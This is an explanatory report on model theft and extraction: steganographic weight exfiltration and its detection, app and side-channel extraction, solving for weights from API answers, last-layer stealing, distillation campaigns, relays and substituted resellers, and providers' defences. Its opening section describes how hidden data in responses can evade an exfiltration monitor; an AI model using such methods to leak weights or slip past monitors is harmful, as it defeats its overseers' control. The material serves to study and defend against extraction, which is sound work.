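*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test for data hidden in a model's responses. A defender can apply it after every response, and the total chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen level however long the monitoring lasts. In trials on four models, the test quickly detected hidden data when the attacker did not know the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a model's output. When the attacker knew the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token (a word or part of a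 word), some attacks went undetected for at least 250 responses.

At 0.03 bits per token, sending a terabyte of weights would take about 270 trillion tokens, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500, the length of a few long answers. A 27-kilobyte description of a training method would take about 7 million. Checks of this kind can make stealing the full weights impractical but still let smaller secrets out.

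### Phones, gadgets and side channels

Traffic limits do not help when the owner ships the model to its users. An app that recognises faces without an internet connection stores its weights on the phone, where the user can examine the app's files. Developers can encrypt the model, but the app has to decrypt it before running it, so the readable weights exist on the phone at least briefly. When the model runs on a server, the model's owner controls the machine as well as the file.

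In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Zhichuang Sun, Ruimin Sun and colleagues (2021) measured how well apps protected their models. Of 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app markets, 1,468 ran machine learning on the phone, and 41 per cent of those did not protect their models at all. The researchers recovered models from 66 per cent of the protected apps they tested, using fairly unsophisticated methods. If the tested apps were typical, an outsider could take models from about 80 per cent of all the machine-learning apps. Most of the recovered models were commercial products, for tasks such as recognising faces, reading bank cards and detecting malware.

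Those figures describe apps from around 2020, but a later study suggests the problem persisted. Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) built DeMistify, a tool that finds models in Android apps and reuses them automatically, and it worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83 per cent). The two studies used different samples and tests of success, so their percentages do not show whether protection got better or worse.

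Better encryption may still leave side channels. A chip's power use and electromagnetic signals vary slightly with the numbers it processes, so someone with measuring equipment nearby may be able to infer those numbers. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) recovered small networks, including their weights, from electromagnetic measurements of microcontrollers, the simple chips inside many household devices. One recovered network recognised handwritten digits about as accurately as the original, at around 98 per cent.

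Measurements may also reveal a model's design but not its weights. In 2024 Kurian, Dubey and colleagues presented TPUXtract, which recovered the layers and settings of networks running on a Google Edge TPU, a small commercial AI chip. A rival with that information would still have to train the model.

Both experiments required physical access to a small device. A frontier model runs across many chips in a guarded data centre, where clean measurements would be much harder to take, and RAND's scores for side channels reflect that difficulty. However, an attacker who wants a small model in a camera or a car may get physical access by buying the product.

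### What the thief has, and what they usually lack

An intruder who copies a complete weight file gets an exact copy of the owner's model, as a leaking employee does, including any watermark the owner had already added. Brown and colleagues tested three ways of hardening weights against theft and found watermarking the most promising because it needed few resources and was reasonably robust. Watermarking can help trace the weights after a theft but does not prevent the theft.

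Some stolen copies are inexact. A thief who compresses the weights heavily may have to train the copy further to restore its performance. A phone app may contain a smaller version of the model that the owner runs on its servers, so the verifier should compare the suspect's model with the version in the app. A model rebuilt from side-channel measurements would contain small errors in many of its weights.

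A thief who steals the weights usually does not get the training data, since a trained model no longer needs it. To fine-tune the copy, perhaps to try to damage a watermark, the thief has to find other data. The owner may be able to produce the original data and training records, but a thief who took only the weights cannot.

The thief also usually lacks the owner's trigger set, a secret collection of inputs with unusual assigned answers that serves as a black-box watermark. The IBM group's altered car pictures are one example. The weights make the model give those answers, but they do not contain a readable list of the inputs. A thief who suspects a watermark but does not know which inputs would reveal it cannot simply program the rival service to refuse them.

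This advantage depends on where the owner keeps the trigger set. Someone who extracts a model from a phone app will not normally find the trigger set there, but an intruder on a company's servers may be able to read much more than one weight file. If the owner stores the trigger set with the training code, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where the agents downloaded private code repositories, could expose it. The thief could then block the secret inputs, train the model to answer them normally, or present them as evidence that the thief owns the model.

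## Rebuilding a model from the answers of its prediction service

Someone without access to a model's weights can still try to copy it from the answers that its prediction service sells. Each answer depends on the weights, so it rules out some of their possible values. For a very simple model, a few answers are enough to determine the weights. For larger models, the copier usually trains a new model, called a surrogate, to imitate the original's answers instead of recovering its weights. Both approaches are called model extraction.

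### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is one of the simplest models that a service can sell. It answers a yes-or-no question with a probability, using one weight for each of the d numbers in the input and one extra constant, b:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here w·x means w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A customer can undo the squeeze by calculating the log-odds of the answer:

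ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

This is a linear equation with d + 1 unknowns (the d weights and b), so the customer can find them all from d + 1 answers, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

Suppose a model has w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, which the customer doesn't know. Three queries reveal everything:

| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
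| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The customer can now work out the model's answer to any input without paying for it. Rounding the probabilities to three decimals, as in the table, has little effect on the recovered parameters, which become b ≈ 0.498 and w ≈ (2.000, −0.996).

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on commercial services and showed that they could rebuild them from the services' answers. They used 650 queries to copy a model for recognising handwritten digits on Amazon's service, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. The number of queries needed depends on how many weights the model has, not on the amount of training data,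 so spending more on data gives the owner no extra protection.

An obvious defence is to return only the label. In the example, the customer would then see "yes", "yes" and "no", which show only that b > 0, w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b < 0. Many other models fit, such as w = (1, −2) with b = 1. More queries can rule out some of these models but can never identify the exact one, because multiplying w and b by ten changes the probabilities without changing any labels.

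However, a copier who only wants the labels doesn't need the probabilities. They need to find the boundary where the answer flips, which in this case is the line 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0. They can do so by testing points on either side, although this takes many more queries, as the averages from Tramèr and colleagues' experiments show:

| Type of model | Queries when the service returns probabilities | Queries when it returns only labels |
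|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 2,050 |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 |

In these tests, hiding the probabilities did not prevent copying, but it meant the copier needed 20 to 100 times as many queries. Rounding the probabilities was a weaker defence. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the copies of logistic regressions, and even with two or three places the copier did far better than with labels alone.

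Neural networks are harder to solve because their equations aren't linear. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) still recovered the weights of small two-layer networks from very precise output scores. The units in these networks output zero until their input passes a threshold, so the network behaves linearly except where a unit switches on or off. An attacker can work out that unit's weights from the change in slope at that point.

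Even perfect recovery produces only one of many equivalent networks. Reordering the units, or doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out, does not change the answers. A verifier who compared the original and recovered weights number by number would find no match unless they first undid such changes.

Cryptographers have since tried to recover networks from labels alone. In 2025 one group showed how to do this in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes that this always holds, because some units are almost always switched on and catching one as it switches becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. The networks tested are also small. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), for example, includes tests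 on LeNet-5, an image classifier from the 1990s.

### Training a surrogate

A rival who wants to sell a similar service doesn't need the original's weights. To imitate the vehicle classifier, they could go through four steps:

1. Choose queries, such as a few thousand public photographs of vehicles.
2. Send them to the owner's service and record the answers.
3. Train a new network to give the same answers.
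4. Find photographs that the new network is unsure about, send those to the service too, and train again.

Probabilities make the third step more effective. Suppose the original looks at a pickup and returns truck 0.70, van 0.25 and car 0.05. The label "truck" would hide the fact that this pickup looks rather like a van. If pₖ is the original's probability for label k and qₖ is the surrogate's, training adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce

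−Σ pₖ ln qₖ

For a given set of original probabilities, this sum is smallest when the two models' probabilities match.

The fourth step, choosing uncertain inputs, doesn't always help. It let Tramèr and colleagues copy two-class logistic regressions with over 99 per cent agreement, using only 827 labels on average. With small neural networks, it worked little better than choosing inputs at random.

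The copier also needs images to send as queries. The threat model in *NaturalFinger* (Yang and Lai, 2023) includes a copier who has the owner's training images without their labels, and one who has to use similar images from elsewhere. To test their fingerprint, Yang and Lai built 15 surrogates of one classifier for each kind of copier, each with a different architecture. A verifier can't line up the weights of two networks with different architectures, so even white-box access may not reveal that one was copied from the other. A black-box watermark may not carry over to the copy either, because the copier is unlikely to send the secret trigger inputs by chance.

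Unlabelled images can greatly reduce the number of queries a copier needs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, Jagielski and colleagues trained a surrogate on 250 answers and the rest of the 50,000 training pictures without labels. It was 88 per cent accurate, compared with about 96 per cent for the original. Ordinary training on 4,000 answers reached 86.5 per cent.

They also imitated a much larger classifier, which its developers had trained on a billion Instagram images. Their best surrogate, trained on the classifier's answers to about 130,000 public photographs, included the correct label among its top five guesses 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with 97.2 per cent for the original. The same method reached 85.1 per cent using the photographs' ordinary public labels. The classifier's answers therefore added only about one percentage point, and most of the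 surrogate's accuracy came from public data and a good training method. An owner who found such a surrogate could show that it had learned from their service, but would find it harder to show how much.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two goals that a copier might have. Accuracy is the chance that the copy gives the correct answer, and fidelity is the chance that it gives the original's answer:

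accuracy = Pr[m′(x) = y]

fidelity = Pr[m′(x) = m(x)]

Here x is an input from some chosen set, y is its correct label, and m(x) and m′(x) are the labels that the original and the copy give it.

Suppose the owner's classifier labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly. A copy that repeats all its answers has 90 per cent accuracy and 100 per cent fidelity. Another copy might also get 90 right but make its ten mistakes on different photographs, in which case the two models would disagree on 20 photographs and fidelity would be 80 per cent. A copy that is more accurate than the original must have less than 100 per cent fidelity, since one that gets 95 right, for example, must disagree with the original on at least five photographs.

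A competitor mainly wants accuracy. Fidelity is more useful to someone who wants to use a copy to study the original's weaknesses, and to a verifier looking for shared mistakes.

Training a surrogate on a model's answers can achieve only limited fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, by repeatedly training surrogates on the same answers from one original. The surrogates agreed with the original on 93.4 per cent of ordinary test pictures. Using the original's starting weights and order of training examples raised agreement only to 93.7 per cent, because graphics processors don't do the arithmetic in exactly the same way each time. Some of their surrogates for a house-number classifier reached 97.6 per cent, so 93.7 per cent is not a general limit.

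Agreement was much lower on unusual inputs. When the starting weights and training order differed, agreement was 67 per cent on pictures altered to cause mistakes and 60 per cent on random noise. Some owners use unusual inputs as fingerprints, and a surrogate that imitates the original well on ordinary photographs could still respond differently to them.

### One layer of a production language model

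For years, researchers could recover exact weights only from small networks. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) were the first to recover them from part of a commercial language model.

To choose its next token, a language model first computes a list of h internal numbers, g(p), from the prompt p. Its last layer then multiplies that list by a matrix W to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

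logits = W·g(p)

The vocabulary is much larger than h. The largest LLaMA model, for instance, has 32,000 tokens and an h of 8,192. As a result, some tokens' scores can be calculated from the others. In a tiny model with three tokens and h = 2, for example, the third token's score might always be the sum of the other two. The scores would then have only two independent directions, however many prompts someone tried, which would reveal that h is 2. The same analysis of a real model's scores gives h and, with more queries, the matrix W.

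Carlini and colleagues tried this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

| Model | Width h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

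OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the recovered layer was nearly identical to the real layer, W, except that it was multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix, G. The service's answers don't contain enough information to separate W from G.

The last layer is a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA it would be about 262 million of 65 billion weights, or 0.4 per cent. The earlier layers are non-linear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to them. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) goes one layer deeper and shows how the pattern of scores can reveal a narrow layer that the simple count misses. A copier would learn about the architecture this way but would still not have that layer's weights.

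None of these services showed customers the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could combine these two features to recover the rest of the list. According to the researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they warned the providers in December 2023. Google and then OpenAI limited the use of both features in the same query by early March 2024. This made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out. Anthropic had never let customers adjust the scores, so its models were not vulnerable to it.

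Many providers now restrict access to token probabilities, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). A threat model for extraction therefore has to specify what a particular service returned at a particular time.

### Distilling a language model

Restricting probabilities does little to stop distillation, which can work from text alone. The copier collects prompts and the original's responses, and then trains another model, often called the student, to make those responses more likely. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁, y₂, …, training reduces

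−Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives each token after seeing the prompt and the tokens before it.

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised distillation in 2015 as a way to make smaller versions of a model, and developers still use it on their own models. It is essentially the same as surrogate training. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) treats "distillation attacks" and "model extraction attacks" as synonyms, although the second term also covers solving for a model's weights.

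Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival laboratories of using its model Claude in this way. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek sought examples of reasoning and also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, while MiniMax and Moonshot AI sought examples of coding and of tool use, in which a model uses other software to carry out a task over many steps.

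Copiers can use the original model's grades for reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The student can learn from these grades without copying the original's text, so a verifier looking for the original's wording in the student's answers might find nothing. Anthropic says that copiers also use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks to train students on.

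### Why copiers want reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the working that a language model writes before its final answer. Training a student model only on the answers to maths problems gives it the results but not the methods. A trace shows how to break a problem into steps, check them and recover from a mistake. It is also much longer than the answer, and the student can learn from every token. In the experiments in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026), DeepSeek's R1 model wrote an average of about 6,100 tokens of reasoning per question.

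The benefit of training on traces can be large, but it depends on the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small student solved 3 per cent of a set of school maths problems after training on questions and answers, and 52 to 55 per cent after training on traces from commercial models. On harder competition problems, traces added at most five percentage points.

Providers have responded by hiding the reasoning traces. OpenAI and Anthropic give customers summaries instead, according to Libon and colleagues. Google usually does the same with Gemini, and reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to get the full reasoning. The protection has had gaps. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that let researchers move traces between OpenAI models.

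Copiers may not need the original model's real reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write a plausible trace from a question, its answer and any summary, and then trained students on these invented traces. When the original was GPT-5.4 mini, one student scored 52.4 per cent on a maths test after this training, compared with 16.4 per cent after training on the answers and summaries alone. Part of that gap may exist because training on answers and summaries made the student worse at maths. In a related experiment, a different student fell from 71.2 to 61.0 per cent on the same test after training on answers alone.

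*RECAST* (2026) and *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) use similar methods that work from final answers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an invented trace need not match the hidden one, as long as it gives the student a similarly useful starting point for improving through reinforcement learning.

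In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) rewrote traces in the style of the student's own model family and found that they taught coding better than the original model's real traces did. Traces made with Zhang and colleagues' method did very badly in the same comparison. The evidence is thin because Wang trained each student only once, and during training the score of the student that learned from real traces went from 66 to 34 per cent and back to 65 on one of the two coding tests. Wang also promotes a data service based on the method.

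If invented traces do work, they make it harder to show which model a student was copied from, because most of the student's training text would be reasoning that the original did not generate. Wang also describes a version in which another model rewrites the answers too, so the student never trains directly on the original's output.

### How much data a student needs

Recent experiments use few examples. Wang used 5,000 for each student model, Libon and colleagues used 5,231 maths questions, and Zhang and colleagues collected the original model's answers to 10,000 questions. The 2025 project s1, which *RECAST* cites for its carefully chosen traces, used only 1,000.

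Ten thousand traces of 6,100 tokens each contain about 61 million tokens. Meta trained the largest LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion, more than 20,000 times as many. The student needs so few because it has already learned language, and often some maths and coding, from other data. *DistillGuard* (2026) starts with a capable open model for this reason, arguing that a realistic copier would do the same. These experiments therefore measure the cost of improving a model at particular tasks, which is much lower than that of building one from scratch.

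Opinions about distillation have changed, perhaps because copiers now have much better open models to start from. Carlini and colleagues wrote in a 2024 blog post that stealing or distilling a model had generally not seemed cheaper than training one. Two years later, Anthropic said that competitors could use distillation to gain powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently.

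Libon and colleagues separate the data budget D, the number of different prompts the copier has, from the query budget Q, the number of times the copier can call the service. If Q is three times D, the copier can send every prompt three times and keep the best answer to each. The distinction matters because good new prompts may cost more than extra calls.

The quality of the collected responses also affects how well the copy performs. Libon and colleagues tested a defence that alters a model's responses to make them less useful for training. Deleting the repetitive passages the defence produced made the student model trained on those responses significantly more accurate, without extra queries. Copiers may therefore be able to overcome a defence that seems to require more data by cleaning the data they already have.

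A copier who wants one skill might therefore need only a few thousand queries, which could pass for a busy customer's ordinary traffic. The campaigns Anthropic describes sought a wider range of abilities and used millions of exchanges, far more than a single account could send without attracting attention.

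## Fraudulent accounts, resellers and relayed services

A copier who wants millions of answers needs many accounts, and the provider may refuse to sell to them. Anthropic, for instance, does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A laboratory there that wants Claude's answers has to pose as someone else or buy access from a reseller. The service returns the same answers any customer would get. Because the copier is hiding who is asking, the best evidence of the deception is usually in the provider's account records.

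### How laboratories get access

Proxy services, known as "transfer stations", pass queries to American models and hide where the queries came from. Their operators open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or use access keys stolen from legitimate customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic said in February that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

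Most of those other customers have nothing to do with distillation. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists professors, students, developers, hobbyists and smaller resellers among them. Tracing an account to a transfer station therefore reveals a breach of the owner's terms, but not necessarily a rival. One set of accounts can also serve several rivals. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba had carried requests from two other companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

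Spreading queries over many accounts makes each one look ordinary. In one case Anthropic describes, almost 300,000 requests arrived in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. A limit on requests per account would not have stopped this. The owner has to work out which accounts belong together, for example from shared payment methods or synchronised timing.

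Some laboratories may not need accounts, because they can buy answers that other people have already collected. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that had logged their users' exchanges. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers that the purpose was to harvest the conversations. A threat model that assumes the suspect chose the queries would not fit a buyer of transcripts, because other people wrote those queries.

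### The allegations of 2026

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

In a White House memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to PC Gamer. He promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate their defences. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not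 hold up over time.

On 10 June Anthropic sent a letter to US senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. The company said actors linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A, on 8 September. They said that distillation had been at the core of development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek of using 12 American models and Moonshot of using 18. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to KEYT.

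Two days after the advisory, Anthropic named seven laboratories. Five of them were also in the advisory, which calls Zhipu by its international brand name, Z.ai. Anthropic added Xiaomi and SenseTime but did not name StepFun. Its two sets of figures cover different periods:

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
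| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | |
| SenseTime | not named | no figure | |

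The totals are hard to compare. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high (roughly 860,000 exchanges against 250,000). The 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba also overlap in time with the 28.8 million in the June letter, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

An exchange does not always produce a training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and that Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact", because training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse.

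### Replies and objections

The Chinese embassy called the April memorandum's claims "pure slander". On 9 September China's commerce ministry called the allegations in the joint advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the United States, and accused Washington of a double standard.

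The accusers agree that distillation is common and often legitimate. Kratsios has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models. American companies also distil one another's models. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this. The ministry's argument defends distillation in general but does not address the alleged use of false accounts.

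Another objection is that the accusers trained on other people's work. CyberScoop points out that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over their own training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, adds that these companies benefited from open-source software, published research and their users' data. Sokhansanj argues that if they could learn from everyone else but stop others from learning from their models, AI capabilities would become more concentrated in a few companies. This is an argument against giving owners new rights over their models' answers, but it is weaker as a defence of using stolen payment cards.

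Sokhansanj also disputes the word "theft". A distiller does not get the weights, copyright does not normally protect a model's outputs, and answers that any account holder can see are hardly trade secrets. A legal claim based on how the distiller gained access is stronger. Breaking a provider's terms of service is generally not enough for liability under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but using false accounts to get around a ban might be. Banning an account may therefore strengthen the owner's later case as well as stop the queries.

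Anthropic's September allegations weaken two points Sokhansanj made in July. Sokhansanj accepted that a trade-secret claim would look different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. Anthropic now says that several laboratories obtained it. Sokhansanj also suggested that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges might be ordinary industry practice. That is harder to say of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks. However, exchanges from July 2026 cannot explain how good DeepSeek's earlier models were.

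### What evidence is public

Anthropic has described its evidence but not released most of it. In February it said it had linked accounts to laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

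Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in these attributions but published no request logs or account records that outsiders could check. Its September report lists web domains and a network address for a fraudulent dating-app operation, but nothing similar for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold such records, since logs contain customers' data and could reveal how it detects distillers. The joint advisory is a second source for the accusations, though perhaps not a fully independent one, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

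Complete logs would show that a laboratory had collected answers, but not that it had trained a particular model on them. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it hasn't published a watermark or fingerprint test of those models. In the IBM formulation's terms, Anthropic has described evidence about how the suspect used m, but the claim that the suspect trained m′ on the answers rests largely on Anthropic's word.

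### Services that relay the original's answers

A suspect's service can also give the owner's answers without copying the model. In a relay, the suspect forwards a customer's query to the original model and presents the reply as its own. Anthropic says that Moonshot did this with customers who believed they were using Moonshot's model Kimi, and that the 300,000 requests described above came from those customers. It also alleges that DeepSeek forwarded requests from selected users of coding tools. The relayed material included working passwords and confidential company documents, whose owners probably did not know that Anthropic was receiving them.

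As with resold access to Mythos, a black-box test of a full relay would show a perfect match, because the owner's model is answering. If a court then ordered the suspect to hand over its weights, the suspect might produce those of a model it had trained independently but was not using for those requests. A white-box test would then show a mismatch. Both results would be correct, but neither would reveal the relay.

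A partial relay can look like a damaged watermark. Suppose the suspect forwards a share r of requests, chosen at random, and answers the rest with its own model. If the original gives the assigned answer to a share a of the trigger inputs, and the suspect's model does so for a share b, the verifier should expect a match rate of about

r·a + (1 − r)·b

With a = 1 and b = 0.02, a service that forwards 30 per cent of its requests would match on about 31 of 100 trigger pictures for the vehicle classifier. A stolen copy might match on as many if its new holder had trained away most of the watermark. Sending the same pictures again could help to distinguish the two, because a single classifier normally repeats its answers, while a service that switches between models at random would give varying ones. If the service instead chose which customers' requests to relay, as Anthropic alleges of DeepSeek,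 one tester might see a perfect match and another none, and repeating the test would not help.

The owner can also test for relaying directly by sending the suspect's service an unusual query and checking whether it appears in the owner's logs. If it does, the service forwarded at least that request. A missing query doesn't rule out relaying, because the service may have reworded it or sent it through an intermediary that keeps no record of the content. The owner could also ban the suspected accounts and see whether the service's answers suddenly change.

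A company that relays requests to another model may later use the answers to train a copy. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved some of the relayed exchanges and used the reasoning in them to train its own models. Xiaomi, by contrast, allegedly answered customers with its own model, MiMo, and later replayed their conversations to Claude to produce training data. A black-box test of MiMo during that period would have found no relay, even if the next version learned from Claude's answers.

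### Resellers that substitute another model

Resellers can cheat customers by charging for a well-known model and supplying a different one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer access to models in places where the providers don't sell them. They identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the unofficial ones.

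*KBF* (2026) describes a cheaper test, which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where different models tend to have learned different facts. The test caught all 155 substitutions that its developers tried and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, a test with a true false-alarm rate of 15 per cent would still have about a 7 per cent chance of raising none. On six real platforms, the test flagged 7 of 28 offerings.

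*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of 20 services that resold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so the link with price is plausible but not firmly established. Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests, and Wu and colleagues confirmed that one of the five billed for the extra tokens.

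A flag does not identify the model behind a service, because hidden instructions, different settings or stored answers can also change the results. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of service and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag. A verifier who accuses a rival's service needs dated records of its answers, because the service may have changed by the time anyone checks.

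Partial substitution, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls "dilution", is harder to detect. The formula for a partial relay applies here too. Suppose the advertised model gets 95 per cent of the test questions right and the substitute gets 35 per cent. Replacing every answer lowers the score to 35, which is easy to notice, but replacing one answer in ten lowers it only to 89. With 100 questions on each side, a gap of six points could easily be due to chance. A dishonest reseller can also prepare for the test, since researchers have shown that fine-tuning can make a weaker model imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

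A reseller that substitutes another model can mislead copiers and verifiers as well as customers. A laboratory that tries to buy Claude's answers from a dishonest reseller may unknowingly train on another model's answers. Its surrogate might then resemble that model, and a test for derivation from Claude could come back negative even though the laboratory had tried to copy Claude. A third-party verifier who gets reference answers through a reseller risks comparing the suspect model with the wrong original.

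### Providers' defences

Providers can try to keep distillers out, or make the answers less useful to those who get in. On 12 October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. The measures mainly protect Claude's reasoning traces, which teach a student model more than summaries do. They have three layers, according to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn:

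- restrictions on who can reuse hidden reasoning and on changes to the conversation that led to it
- classifiers that detect and block attempts to extract the reasoning
- tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and charges for blocked requests

Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack.

Anthropic reports that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times less reasoning than before, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The figure comes from the company's own measurements, which it calls "early evidence". A distiller may still collect ordinary answers and invent plausible reasoning for them. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found that some defences that seem to work straight after distillation fail once the copier trains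 the student model further. Any estimate of what distillers extract could also miss campaigns that escaped detection.

Anthropic puts the classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. If that means fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, the classifiers could still block almost 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. If one request in 1,000 is a real extraction attempt and the classifiers catch them all, up to half of the blocked requests could come from innocent customers. Since 24 September, customers have had to pay for requests blocked by a classifier whose false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent, so some are charged for legitimate requests that get no answer.

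The other restrictions also have drawbacks. Some developers have to update software that edits earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' requests, which amounted to trillions of tokens. A provider that does nothing keeps earning money from such customers, at least when their payments are genuine, so it has a short-term reason not to investigate them closely.

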